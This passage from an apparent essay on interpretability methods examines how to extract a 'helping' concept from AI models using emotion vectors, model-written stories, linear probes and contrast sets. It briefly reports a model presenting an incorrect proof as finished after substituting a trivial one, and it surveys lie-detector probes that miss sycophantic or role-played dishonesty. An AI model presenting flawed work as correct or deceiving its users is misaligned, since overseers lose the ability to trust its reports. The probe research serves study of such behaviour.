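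In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 205,200 new stories, then ran the same test on Gemma 2 27B, an open model not trained as an assistant. The top passages again fit the emotion, but the single most active token often did not. For 53% of the vectors, it was a numeral, a punctuation mark, a blank or a function word such as "the". Random directions peaked on such tokens 66% of the time, so the emotion vectors did only somewhat better.

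Sixteen vectors for kinds of fear also shared many of their peaks, and Hollowell writes that together they behave like "a single racing-heart detector". The story prompt banned the word "afraid" and called for bodily sensations instead, so it may have caused this by replacing one correlate of fear with another.

The passages that activate a vector most strongly also cannot show which cases it misses, because those cases never rank near the top. The top hundred passages for a helping vector might all show people being helped and giving thanks, yet the vector could still fail to activate on a passage about a mechanic whose repair goes unnoticed.

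To test whether a vector merely detects the emotion's name, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote twelve messages that each suggest an emotion without naming it, such as one from a parent whose daughter has just taken her first steps. They measured activations just before the model's reply, and each emotion's vector generally responded to the message written for it. Gemma failed Hollowell's strict version of the test on all twelve messages. Hollowell then adjusted for each vector's usual level of activity, which put the intended emotion in the top fifteen every time, but does not count this as a result because the adjustment came after the failure. Gemma also has no assistant's turn, so Hollowell measured at the end of the user's message, where the signal was weaker in Claude too.

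In Claude, the "loving" vector was active in all twelve scenarios, apparently because the model was preparing a sympathetic reply. A helping vector would have this problem even more, because the model is nearly always about to help someone just before an assistant's reply. A designer should therefore measure the vector in the middle of a story instead.

Scenarios that don't name the emotion still differ in many other ways. *AIPsy-Affect* (2026), which presents a set of short emotional scenes with matched neutral versions, warns that a probe might respond to a scene of admiration because it is interesting. To control for such differences, Sofroniew and colleagues also wrote prompts in which only a number changes. In one, a user reports taking a dose of Tylenol for back pain. According to Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general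 readers, activation of the "afraid" vector rises and activation of the "calm" vector falls as the dose becomes life-threatening. Topic, tone and vocabulary stay the same, so they can't explain the change.

The dose test does not separate fear from danger, though, because a larger dose brings more of both. In another version, the user feels great, is no longer in pain and wants more Tylenol. The "terrified" vector was still more active for 8,000 milligrams than for 1,000, even while the model was reading the user's words. Sofroniew and colleagues interpret this as the model's assessment of the situation, not of the speaker's feelings. If so, a vector built from stories about terrified people responds to danger even when the person facing it is cheerful.

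Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, argues that this ambiguity affects the whole method. People describe situations in emotional language, so a vector for "desperate" might track an agent running out of options. The stories contain both the emotion and the situation, and the extraction can't separate them. In one of Peiris's examples, a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, attempted an impossible proof. The "desperate" vector rose during the attempts and fell once the model settled on a trivial substitute. The "hopeful" and "satisfied" vectors then rose as it presented an incorrect proof.

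That example is weak evidence for Peiris's view, since a person who wrongly believed the proof was correct would be satisfied too. But the general point still applies to helping. Stories about helping nearly always include somebody with a problem and somebody able to solve it. A vector built from them might track that situation whether or not the capable person helps.

A designer can also check which words a pattern makes the model more likely to produce. In Claude, the "guilty" vector promoted "guilt", "conscience" and "shame". *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) shows that this check can expose a mistake that a reading test misses. In a Llama model, the features that best distinguished texts about boredom, excitement and confusion promoted words for typical scenes: "waiting" for boredom, "festival" and "concert" for excitement, and "street" and "sidewalk"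 for confusion. A search for helping might fail in the same way by finding a pattern that promotes "suitcase", "stairs" and "wheelchair".

### What replications on open models add

The arrangement of the emotion vectors relative to one another is the result that replicates best. In Claude, the main axis of variation among the vectors correlates at 0.81 with human ratings of pleasantness, and the next axis at 0.66 with ratings of arousal, or intensity. Hollowell found correlations of 0.72 and 0.67 in Gemma 2, but the arousal axis appeared only in the later layers and with the full set of 171 emotions, so Hollowell does not count it as replicated. Van der Ben and colleagues found peak correlations with pleasantness between 0.72 and 0.83 in their two models.

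Their results for arousal depended on which model wrote the stories. Each of their two models wrote a full set and read both sets. The correlation with arousal never exceeded 0.21 in either model with Apertus's stories, but it reached 0.45 in one and 0.41 in the other with Gemma's. What a researcher finds in a model therefore depends partly on the examples, even when the prompt for the stories is much the same.

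A sensible arrangement of the vectors is also weak evidence that any one of them represents its concept. Hollowell repeated the analysis using only Gemma's token embeddings, the fixed vectors it assigns to tokens before any layer processes the text. The correlation with pleasantness was already 0.48, and the vectors for "afraid" and "scared" had a cosine of 0.96. Much of the arrangement therefore comes from the words in the stories and requires no understanding of what happens in them.

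### The recipe rewritten for helping

Most of the 100 topics would suit helping as well as emotions. For example, when a neighbour's tree falls on someone's property or a tenant receives an eviction notice, a character may or may not help. The designer would ask for stories in which the main character helps another person, and would ban "help", "assist", "aid" and similar words. The ban should work, since Hollowell checked 300 of Claude's emotion stories by hand and found none that used the forbidden word.

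The greater difficulty is that the model replaces the word with stock details. In two of the five sample stories that Sofroniew and colleagues print for "nervous", a character keeps wiping his palms on his jeans. Stories about helping would probably be full of grateful smiles and sighs of relief. The designer could counter this by randomly choosing, for each story, whether the recipient asks for anything, whether anyone says thank you, whether anyone is watching and whether the tone is warm. Those four choices give 16 combinations, so she would need 16 stories per topic instead of 12. She should make the same random choices for the comparison stories, so that thanks are equally common in both sets.

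Choosing comparison concepts takes more thought for helping than for emotions, where each emotion could serve as a comparison for the others. The natural comparisons are other things people do to one another, such as obeying, flattering, thanking, selling to, competing with, ignoring and harming. If most of these are hostile, the subtraction leaves in everything that distinguishes pleasant encounters from unpleasant ones. If they include teaching and comforting, which are usually ways of helping, the subtraction removes part of the target.

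A long list also does less than one might expect, as some invented figures show. Suppose there are 171 concepts, as before, and the designer has *not* randomised the thanks. Thanks occur in 60% of the helping stories, in all the stories about thanking and in 5% of the stories for the other 169 concepts. The average over all concepts is

(0.60 + 1.00 + 169 × 0.05) / 171 ≈ 0.06.

Subtracting this from 0.60 leaves 0.54, so 90% of the thanking remains. Subtracting the mean removes what *all* the concepts share, such as being fiction, but it barely reduces something that mostly accompanies one of them. Including "thanking" among the comparison concepts hardly changes that.

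Copying the recipe exactly could do the most damage in the neutral text. Sofroniew and colleagues generated theirs with a prompt in which a person asks an AI for something and the AI "provides a helpful response". These dialogues contain no emotion, but they involve a lot of helping. If the amount of helping varies within them, for instance between the request and the answer, helping could be among the components that the recipe removes.

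In the earlier example with three invented neurons, the direction found was (0.8, 0, 0.6), where the first neuron follows helping and the third follows the word "help". If the neutral text varies only along the third neuron, projecting out that variation leaves (0.8, 0, 0), which follows only helping. If it varies only along the first, the projection leaves (0, 0, 0.6), which follows only the word. A designer would do better to use timetables, property descriptions and accounts of people working alone as the neutral text, or could skip the projection, since it contributed little for emotions.

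The table shows what the recipe would do to the six rivals listed earlier, and to a seventh that the stories introduce, if the designer has not randomised anything.

| Correlate | What acts on it | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| The word "help" | The ban in the story prompt | Little |
| A fictional depiction | The comparison stories, which are also fiction | Almost nothing |
| The recipient's thanks | One comparison concept among many | Most of it |
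| Human approval | One comparison concept at best | Most of it |
| Obedience | One comparison concept among many | Most of it, if recipients usually ask first |
| A pleasant tone | The warm comparison concepts | Depends on how many of them are warm |
| Somebody in need | Only comparison stories in which a need goes unmet | Nearly all of it |

Randomising would control for thanks, approval, requests and tone, to the extent that the model can write convincing stories to specification. It cannot control for need, because giving someone something they don't need hardly counts as helping. The designer has to add need to the comparison stories by including characters in trouble whom nobody helps.

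Another way to remove a surviving correlate is to find its direction and project it out. Shou and Guan do this with two ingredients of jealousy, the other person's superiority and how much the matter means to the jealous person. For helping, the designer might extract a direction from stories about thanking and remove it. But when people thank someone, it is usually for help, so the thanking direction will contain some helping, and projecting it out will remove that too.

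Suppose that one neuron follows helping and another follows thanks. The helping stories give the direction (0.8, 0.6) and the thanking stories give (0.6, 0.8). The projection of one on the other is 0.96, and removing it gives

(0.8, 0.6) − 0.96 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.224, −0.168),

which becomes (0.8, −0.6) when scaled back to length one. Thanks now count *against* a scene. A system that valued this direction would prefer an unthanked favour to an identical one that earned a thank-you, and might take trouble to avoid being thanked.

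### Whose idea of helping the pattern represents

Sofroniew and colleagues acknowledge that their vectors "may be biased toward stereotypical or explicit expressions of emotion", a caveat Hollowell quotes. The objection is serious for a designer who wants to build a motive. If the helpers the model imagines are all cheerful people who carry things for the elderly, the pattern captures the model's stereotype of helping and may leave out the nurse who refuses to give a dangerous dose.

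One reason to have the model imagine the examples is that the designer is looking for the *model's* concept, a pattern it uses to predict people and judge plans. The designer's own examples may not correspond to any such pattern. Sofroniew and colleagues use stories written by the model for a similar reason. They say the stories reflect what it associates with each emotion.

I think the reply is partly right, but it equates a concept with its typical examples. A person asked to imagine a bird will probably picture something like a robin, but still knows that a penguin is a bird. Likewise, a model might write only about suitcases and still judge correctly, if asked, that the nurse was helping. The stories would then leave out part of the model's own concept.

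The designer can therefore test the pattern by asking the model whether someone is helping in a range of unusual cases and checking whether the pattern's activity matches its answers. If the model answers that the nurse's refusal is helping but the pattern is inactive, the stories were too narrow and the designer should ask for more unusual ones. If the model answers that the nurse isn't helping, and that answer accurately reflects its concept of helping, then its concept differs from the designer's, and better examples of what the model already counts as helping won't fix that.

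The reply also assumes that the writer and the reader are the same model. Hollowell's vectors come from Gemma reading Claude's stories, so they show how Gemma represents emotion as Claude depicts it. Khan and colleagues used no invented stories and extracted eight emotion directions from 7,417 short texts that people had labelled. A simple classifier given only a tweet's scores on these directions could tell positive tweets from negative ones about 90% of the time. Text from outside the model can therefore evoke usable patterns, at least for a distinction as broad as positive versus negative feeling.

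An assistant such as Claude has a further source of bias, because its developers trained it to be helpful in a particular sense that involves answering requests politely. When it imagines helping, it may draw more on that sense than on the wider one it learned from human writing. Comparing its stories with those of a model without such training would be an easy way to check.

### What a system without language would need

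The prompt in this method picks out a concept by name and makes the model produce many different examples of it. A system without language has no names, so the designer would have to find another way to pick out the concept and to produce varied examples.

A world model that can run forward could still produce examples. The designer might show it a man at the foot of a staircase with a heavy suitcase and a stranger nearby, and have it repeatedly predict what happens next. In some of the predicted futures, the stranger carries the suitcase. People have to pick out those futures, so the system must be able to turn its predictions into pictures they can label. The designer would then be collecting labelled examples from scenes the system generated.

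She could also try to teach the system a substitute for the word, such as a tone played during scenes of helping until the tone alone evokes the concept. But the same problem would then arise earlier, while the system is learning the tone, since it might associate the tone with thanks or with somebody in need.

A brain-like AGI of the kind Byrnes describes would probably learn to understand speech, since he imagines it learning from videos in which people talk. But it might not follow instructions. A language model asked for a story about helping will normally write one, whereas a brain-like AGI could hear the same request and think about something else.

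The story recipe does not depend on the model's cooperation. Sofroniew and colleagues took their recordings while the model was reading the finished stories, and Hollowell's results show that a different model can write them. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) reported that, across nine small models, extraction based on generating text separated emotions better than extraction based on comprehension. But Jeong's follow-up, *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026), concludes that this advantage was specific to the first experiment's settings. A designer could therefore have a language model write the stories and then play them aloud to the AGI, which would only have to listen and understand.

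## Training a probe on labelled examples

If people have already labelled scenes as helping or not helping, a designer can train a small model, called a *probe*, to predict the label from the world model's activations. Most probes are linear, so they score an activation with a weighted sum, as a projection does. Training adjusts the weights until the probe sorts the labelled examples as well as it can, rather than computing them with a single subtraction as a difference in means does. Kim and colleagues popularised the method for image networks in 2018 and called the resulting direction a *concept activation vector*.

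### How the fitting works

The probe has one weight per neuron, which together form the vector v, and one extra number b that sets the cut-off. For an activation z, it computes the score v · z + b and converts it into a probability with the logistic function

σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

A score of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a score of 2 gives 88% and a score of −2 gives 12%. Training looks for the v and b that make the *logistic loss* as small as possible:

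L(v, b) = −(1/n₊) Σ₊ log σ(v · z + b) − (1/n₋) Σ₋ log(1 − σ(v · z + b)).

The first sum adds the penalties for the n₊ examples of helping, and the second adds those for the n₋ comparison examples. A helping scene that scores 2 has a penalty of 0.13, and one that scores −2 has a penalty of 2.13, so confident mistakes have the most influence on the weights.

When some weighting sorts every training example correctly, the loss has no minimum. Doubling all the weights makes each probability more extreme and the loss smaller, so the weights grow without limit unless the designer penalises large ones (regularisation). In this case, only the direction of v is meaningful. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, point out that even the direction depends on the training algorithm. Ordinary gradient descent tends towards the direction that leaves the widest gap between the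 two groups, while Adam, a popular alternative, arrives at a different direction.

In the earlier example with three invented neurons, which followed helping, the presence of people and the word "help", the direction with the widest gap for the four training scenes is proportional to (3, 1, 3). It gives both helping scenes a score of 30 and the comparisons 7 and 11, so the cut-off is 20.5. The man who silently clears his neighbour's snow scores 18 and is classified as not helping, while the actor who reads the word "help" scores 23 and is classified as helping. The difference in means at least classified the silent favour correctly, though only just.

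If the designer labels those two scenes and trains again on all six, the widest-gap direction becomes proportional to (35, 13, 7). When this direction is scaled to length one, its weight on the word "help" falls from 0.69 to 0.18, and its weight on helping rises from 0.69 to 0.92. The weight on the presence of people also rises a little, because the comparison scenes nearest the cut-off happen to have fewer people.

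A rare counterexample can change a trained probe more than it changes a difference in means. If 99 of 100 helping scenes contain the word "help", the word keeps 99% of its influence on the difference in means, but the one scene without it can incur a large logistic loss and pull the probe's weights away from the word. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues give much the same explanation for why, on images, trained probes kept improving with more examples and differences in means did not.

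### Labelling video second by second

Byrnes's thought assessor is a probe of this kind that trains while the rest of the system is still learning. In his proposal, the AGI watches YouTube videos, and people's labels mark the seconds in which a quality such as "this involves being helpful" is present. The assessor takes the current thought, guesses whether the quality is present, and uses the label to correct itself. If it is linear and uses the logistic function, each labelled second changes its weights by

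Δv = η (y − p) z,

where y is 1 or 0 according to the label, p is the assessor's probability and η is a small step size. This is one step of gradient descent on the logistic loss. Byrnes doesn't require assessors to be linear, and expects some to be far larger than others, but a larger one would learn from the same labels.

The formula also shows how the assessor can learn a correlate of the target concept. Suppose all the weights start at zero, the step size is 0.1 and the first labelled second has the activation (4, 3, 5). The assessor's probability is 0.5, so the weights increase by 0.05 × (4, 3, 5) = (0.2, 0.15, 0.25). The neuron for the word "help" gains more weight than the neuron for helping because it was more active at that moment. Only seconds that contain helping without the word, or the word without helping, can correct this.

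Training an assessor while the system learns has an advantage over fitting a probe to a finished model, because the assessor's weights can adjust as the system's pattern for helping develops. But Byrnes would freeze the assessors when the labelled videos end and the system goes to work. He acknowledges that the system may have to return to labelled videos from time to time to keep the assessors up to date with its changing world model.

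The timing of the labels matters too. A person who presses a key on recognising an act of helping will press it a second or two late. By then the suitcase may be at the top of the stairs and its owner may be saying thank you. The labels would then match thanking better than helping, even though the labeller had the right concept in mind. Labelling the whole scene avoids the delay but also includes what happened before and after the help.

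For "human flourishing", Byrnes would label both good examples of it and the moments when someone says the words. He expects the assessor to attach most strongly to the concept itself, and less to related ones such as happiness, love and wisdom. If the designer used this scheme for helping, she would label the actor's line as a positive example, which would teach the assessor the mistake she wants to avoid. She would do better to label only the acts. Even then, the videos show other people helping, and the system may not apply the assessor to its own helping.

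Byrnes's 30,000 monitoring assessors, one for every word in the dictionary, would need labels of the same kind. He also mentions Cyc, a hand-built database of common-sense knowledge, as a source of hundreds of thousands more concepts. He hopes the assessors would add only about 1% to the cost of running the system, but says he doesn't know.

The labels could be the larger burden. Labelling one hour of video once per second for 30,000 words would take 108 million yes-or-no labels. People could not supply that many, and taking them from subtitles would produce assessors that detect when words are spoken. A language model that watches the video might do better. The readings would also be noisy. If each assessor were wrongly active 1% of the time, about 300 of them would be wrong at any given moment.

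For a designer who only wants to find helping, the dictionary is useful mainly because it includes concepts that could be confused with helping. Assessors for "thank", "obey", "smile" and "applaud" would train on the same videos as the one for "help". If the outputs for "help" and "thank" rise and fall together throughout, the videos can't separate the two concepts and she needs different videos. Byrnes suggests a similar check after deployment, when assessors that diverge in unfamiliar ways could be a sign that the system has reached a situation its labels did not cover.

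### Probes trained without the concept

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues measured how well a probe can do with correlates alone. They worked with ResNet50, a network trained to classify photographs, and 148 kinds of object, including horses, cars and buildings. For horses, the procedure was as follows:

1. Train an ordinary probe on the network's activations for 50 images with a horse and 50 without.
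2. Run this probe on more images without horses, and collect 50 that it wrongly classifies as having one.
3. Train a second probe that treats those 50 false positives as the horses, with the original horse-free images as the comparison.
4. Test both probes on the same new images, 100 with a horse and 100 without.

The second probe trains on no horses, so it has to rely on whatever misled the first one, such as a pasture. Yet across all 148 objects, these probes averaged 74% accuracy at detecting the real object, compared with 81% for ordinary probes and 50% for guessing. Probes trained without any examples of the concept thus achieved 24 of the 31 percentage points by which ordinary probes beat guessing. An accuracy in the seventies therefore can't show that a probe has found its concept, and the extra seven points are a small margin from which to infer a motive.

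The experiment also suggests that the ordinary probes themselves relied on correlates. The mean cosine similarity between an ordinary direction and its false-positive counterpart was 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the directions for sinks and toilets, which tend to appear in the same rooms.

This second conclusion is less secure than the first. The ordinary probe selected the images that trained its counterpart, and both probes used the same comparison images, so they were bound to be somewhat similar. A photograph of a cow might also partly activate the network's own pattern for horses. If so, part of what the two probes share would be the concept after all.

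Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested this more directly by replacing the backgrounds of the test images with random scenes, which leaves the horse but removes the pasture. In this part of the study, the accuracy of ordinary probes fell from 83% to 55%, and that of differences in means from 80% to 54%. Such composites look unnatural and may confuse the network itself. But on the same composites, the accuracy of probes trained with object outlines, which show where the concept is in the image, fell only from 63% to 59%, though it had less room to fall.

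Pictures of what the probes responded to were consistent with this. The direction for cars responded to roads and vegetation. The direction for buildings often responded to the upper corners of the image, a rival to "building" that few designers would have thought to list. This may be because sky in those corners indicates an outdoor photograph.

The same procedure would work for helping. The designer would run her probe on scenes in which nobody helps and watch the ones it flags. If many show customers thanking salesmen, she knows the probe has picked up thanking as a correlate of helping. She could then add these scenes to the comparison examples and retrain. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also tried projecting out the false-positive direction, which made the roads and vegetation less prominent in the direction for cars, but they acknowledge that extra comparison examples might work better.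 The designer would have to search among scenes of helping that the probe scores low to find the mechanic whose repair goes unnoticed.

### What held-out accuracy measures

Researchers usually test a probe by training it on some labelled examples and measuring its accuracy on the rest. The failed emotion probe of Sofroniew and colleagues shows that this test can establish little. They wanted to know whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 keeps an active record of a speaker's emotion even while the speaker talks about something else. They generated dialogues in five conditions, each with an introduction describing how a character feels. They then trained one probe to choose among 15 emotions, setting aside 10% of the data for testing.

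| What the character does | Accuracy on held-out dialogues |
|---|---|
| Expresses the emotion naturally | 71% |
| Hides the emotion | 76% |
| Discusses a neutral topic | 39% |
| Writes a story | 76% |
| Discusses other people | 83% |

Guessing would be right 6.7% of the time, so even in its worst condition the probe was right almost six times as often as chance. But in ordinary documents its activity was very low throughout, and its strongest responses had little to do with emotion. The table shows that the probe did better when characters discussed other people than when they expressed their own feelings, which is unexpected for an emotion probe and may reflect the quirks the researchers suspected in the training dialogues.

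Held-out examples come from the same source as the training examples, so they share its quirks. If every helping scene in a collection ends with thanks and no other scene does, a probe that only detects thanks will score perfectly on the held-out scenes. High accuracy on held-out scenes therefore shows that the probe hasn't merely memorised individual scenes, but not that it tracks helping. To check that, the designer has to test it on scenes from another source, ideally ones where helping occurs without its usual accompaniments, such as thanks.

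Sofroniew and colleagues also allow that the model may track a speaker's emotion in a form that a linear probe can't detect. It might store the emotion at an earlier point in the text and retrieve it when needed. If so, a probe can fail to find information that the model has, even if the probe scores well on its training material.

### Random labels and surface features

A probe can also succeed by memorising its training material, even when the activations have no special pattern for the concept. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, introduced a *control task* to test for this in probes that predict parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They gave each word an arbitrary label and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. Because the labels are arbitrary, a probe can predict them only by memorising which word has which. *Selectivity*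 is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

Considering selectivity as well as accuracy can change which part of a model looks best. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on its second, but the second-layer probes were much more selective. Hewitt and Liang also found that linear probes for parts of speech were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy, which is one reason to prefer linear probes.

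*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that this control is too different from the real task. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, depending on the sentence, but it always has the same label in the control task. The best strategy for the control task is therefore pure memorisation, which would not be enough for real language.

A more serious limitation for the designer is that random labels remove every correlation at once. Suppose thanks occur in 90% of helping scenes and 10% of the comparisons. A probe that responds only to thanks will be 90% accurate on the real labels and about 50% accurate on random ones. Its selectivity is 40 points, the same as that of a probe that detects helping with 90% accuracy. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of AI models, takes high selectivity to indicate that the activations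 encode the target property. That inference would be wrong here, because the probe responds to thanks rather than helping.

A designer can fix this by randomising less. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which internal states from a language model's step-by-step reasoning will produce the right answer when researchers copy them into another run. Early states succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The researchers therefore shuffled the real labels only among states from the same position. A probe that detected only position would do as well on the shuffled labels as on the real ones.

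They measured performance by *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. A perfect probe gets 1, guessing gets 0.5, and a probe that always scores the negative example higher gets 0. Probes trained on the real labels beat those trained on shuffled labels by an average of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in another, so they were detecting more than position. To test a probe for helping, the designer would shuffle the labels separately among scenes with thanks and scenes without. A probe that responds only to thanks would then have a selectivity of about zero.

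As another control, the designer trains the best classifier she can without the model's activations, using only surface features such as the words in the transcript, the length of the scene and the loudness of the voices. If this classifier separates helping from the comparisons with 88% accuracy, a probe's 90% accuracy is weak evidence that the probe relies on the world model's concept of helping.

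Subtracting a surface baseline's accuracy from a probe's can give a misleading measure of the concept's contribution, as Braun (2026) explains in *Excess Separability*. To detect whether a language model had seen a set of test questions during training, Braun compared probes with a strong surface baseline that included short character sequences, text length and how predictable the text was to another model. In simulations with nothing to detect, a test based on the difference between the two accuracies gave a false alarm 3% of the time with 96 surface features and 99% of the time with 1,200. The larger baseline was harder to fit from the same number of examples, so its accuracy fell from 65% to 57%, and the probe looked better by comparison.

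A designer should therefore report both accuracies and distrust a small difference between them. Equal accuracies would not show that the system lacks a concept of helping, because the scenes may be easy enough to sort by surface features alone.

### Whether honesty probes work in new situations

Probes for truth and honesty provide the best evidence on how probes for abstract properties behave outside their training examples. Like helping, truth and honesty have no characteristic sight or sound, and they usually occur alongside other things. All the 2026 results here concern language models.

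Probes often still work when the subject matter changes. *Rift* (2026) describes a lie probe for a small Qwen model that was trained on lies about one of three subjects (geography, science or history) and then perfectly separated lies from honest answers about the other two (AUROC 1). But the dialogues all used the same template, and the paper acknowledges that the probe may have learned to recognise the template. Success on new subjects is weak evidence that a probe has learned the intended concept if everything else stays the same.

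The wording of the prompt can matter more than the subject of the examples. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), truth probes trained on one kind of arithmetic worked well on factual statements, with an AUROC of 0.96, but probes trained on another kind worked poorly. The second set also reached 0.96 when the prompt told the model to assess whether what it was reading was true. On harder tasks, the probes failed even with such instructions.

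In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) compared a wider range of cases. Probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth, including definitions, logic, ethics and facts about fictional worlds, worked well on the other four. They almost completely failed on two kinds of lying, with an AUROC of about 0.55. In one, the model changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. In the other, the user asked the model to play a dishonest person, so a true statement went against what the user expected.

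A probe trained on all the kinds together did well on each of them, so the model had directions that covered every case, and probes trained on narrower sets had missed them. This is encouraging for finding a concept of helping. If a probe trained on people carrying things fails on teaching and lending, the designer should try a broader set of labels before concluding that the system lacks a general concept.

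Ying and colleagues could also predict where a probe would fail by comparing its direction with that of a probe trained on the new cases. They used a cosine that gives more weight to dimensions along which the activations actually vary:

cos_Σ(v, w) = vᵀΣw / √(vᵀΣv · wᵀΣw),

where Σ is the covariance of the test activations. This measure explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, against 56% for the ordinary cosine. The ordinary cosine of 0.62 between Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues' two kinds of probe is thus only a rough guide to how much they have in common.

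Further training can also make a probe less reliable on unfamiliar cases. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, truth probes detected agreement with a mistaken user moderately well before the model was trained as an assistant (AUROC 0.74), but less well afterwards (0.62). A brain-like AGI that keeps learning could change in similar ways, so a probe that once worked on unfamiliar cases might stop working on them.

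Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, investigated what the probes were tracking when they failed. They took eight probes from earlier work and built tests in which truth conflicted with a property that usually accompanies it. In one test, the model has to answer "What is 7+6?" in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", uses the wrong brackets, while the false answer, "[11]", follows the instruction. On the main model, all but one of the earlier probes scored between 0.03 and 0.39, which means they mostly ranked the false answer as more truthful. They had learned to detect whether the model was following instructions. The remaining probe ranked answers the wrong way round in another test, so its success here does not show that it tracks truth.

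Obedience is one of the concepts that can be confused with helping, and the two are probably even harder to separate in an assistant, because its helpful answers nearly always follow instructions. A probe for helping trained on an assistant's conversations would probably be largely a probe for compliance. A system with a high valence on that direction would shred the asylum file if the manager ordered it to.

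Von Klinski and colleagues fixed this by changing the labelled examples. They trained a new linear probe on simple facts and added prompts with instructions to give the wrong answer. The new probe scored 1 on the test with the brackets, but this was expected because its training was designed for that purpose. Its performance on a different task is better evidence. When the model was instructed to play characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, the probe still separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98. One of the earlier probes scored 0.90 when the true answers came from a neutral assistant, but only 0.33 when both answers appeared under the character's instructions.

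*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) found a similar improvement. Truth probes trained only on contexts in which the model complied scored near zero on deceptive ones, while probes trained on a mixture scored 1. In one comparison, two probes were perfect on held-out compliant examples, but on the same trials outside that setting, one scored 0.08 and the other 0.99. The designer could not have learned which probe to trust by testing on more compliant examples.

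A probe can still track unknown correlates after the known ones are removed. On Gemma 4, one of the earlier probes passed all three of von Klinski and colleagues' tests almost perfectly, yet scored only 0.17 with the role-played characters. They conclude that the probe was probably tracking something they had not identified.

Very tight control over the examples can cause a different problem, because the probe may not work on more varied cases. In *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction that separates working programs from faulty ones. They made pairs that differed only in one small error, such as a plus sign changed to a minus. On one of their two benchmarks, the direction separated such pairs very accurately but did not help to choose the correct program from several real attempts. Real attempts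 can fail in many ways that a changed sign doesn't represent. Similarly, a probe for helping trained only on whether the suitcase reaches the top of the stairs might fail to detect whether a loan helped the borrower.

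## Contrast sets: examples that differ only in the concept

Von Klinski and colleagues repaired their truth probes by changing the examples. A *contrast set* applies the same idea from the start. It is a collection of contrast pairs, each made of two inputs that match in every respect the designer can control except the target concept. For example, in one story a stranger carries a man's suitcase up the station stairs. In its partner, the same stranger passes the same man on the same stairs without helping. The designer records the activations for both inputs in each pair and takes a difference in means.

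### What subtraction removes and what it keeps

Suppose that the parts of a scene simply add up in the activation. Every scene contains a background vector m, which covers people, stairs, daylight and so on. Helping adds a vector u of length one. Thanks add a vector w, also of length one and at right angles to u. If 90% of the helping scenes and 10% of the other scenes contain thanks, the two averages are

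m + u + 0.9w for helping, and m + 0.1w for the rest,

and the difference is u + 0.8w. The background has cancelled, although the designer never had to identify it. The thanks have not, because they are more common on one side. Their weight in the result is the difference between the two rates, 0.9 − 0.1. The cosine between this direction and u is 1/√(1 + 0.8²), or about 0.78.

| Helping scenes with thanks | Other scenes with thanks | Difference | Cosine with u |
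|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | u + 0.8w | 0.78 |
| 60% | 50% | u + 0.1w | 0.995 |
| 50% | 50% | u | 1 |
| 100% | 0% | u + w | 0.71 |

The designer can therefore leave thanks in her scenes as long as they are about equally common on both sides, and a small imbalance does little harm.

In the last row, every scene with helping includes thanks, and no other scene does. More scenes of the same kind would only make the estimate of u + w more precise. A better fitting method would not help either, because w alone sorts these scenes as well as u does.

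### Matched stories for 1,036 concepts

*From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026) built contrast sets for 1,036 pairs of a concept and its opposite, chosen for their relevance to AI safety. Each pair starts from a short description of the contrast. For "genuine goal pursuit" and "reward hacking", one agent works towards the real objective while another exploits the reward system for credit. A language model then invents a setup and writes two stories from it, one for each side. The researchers used five languages, ten genres, ten setups for each combination and two models as writers. This produced 1,000 stories per side and just over two million in all, for about $500.

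The shared setup addresses a weakness in the method of Sofroniew and colleagues, which compares stories about one emotion with independently written stories about the others. Independent stories can differ in topic or style for reasons unrelated to the emotion.

To find out how many stories a direction needs, Scherbakov and colleagues extracted each direction repeatedly from separate samples, in three language models of 8 to 9 billion parameters. With 8 stories per side, two directions for the same pair had a median cosine of 0.39 to 0.47, depending on the model, yet each sorted new stories fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.93. With 128 stories per side, the cosine rose to between 0.91 and 0.93. When the researchers split the full 1,000 into two halves, the cosine was 0.994 or 0.995. A direction can therefore classify well with far fewer stories than it needs to become stable. This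 matters to a designer who wants to attach valence to the direction, because she needs the direction itself to be right.

As a rough estimate from the same figures, keeping matched stories together reduces random error about as much as collecting four times as many stories. If the only error comes from the random choice of stories, two directions from N stories per side should have a cosine of about N/(N + k), where k reflects how much individual stories vary. The results for 8 and 128 stories, where the researchers sampled the two sides independently, fit a k of about 11. The split into halves, which kept every story with its partner, fits a k just below 3.

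This kind of agreement is weak evidence that the direction is right, because two large samples could both give almost exactly u + 0.8w.

A harder test is to apply a direction to a kind of story that was not used to find it. Scherbakov and colleagues left out one language, genre or writer at a time and tested the direction on the omitted stories, and the median AUROC was at least 0.993 in every case. The directions themselves agreed less well. Those from the two writers had a median cosine of about 0.87, compared with roughly 0.95 when the researchers held out a language and 0.92 when they held out a genre. So the direction depends somewhat on who wrote the stories, and this comparison would miss any habit both writers might share, such as ending every kind deed with a grateful smile.

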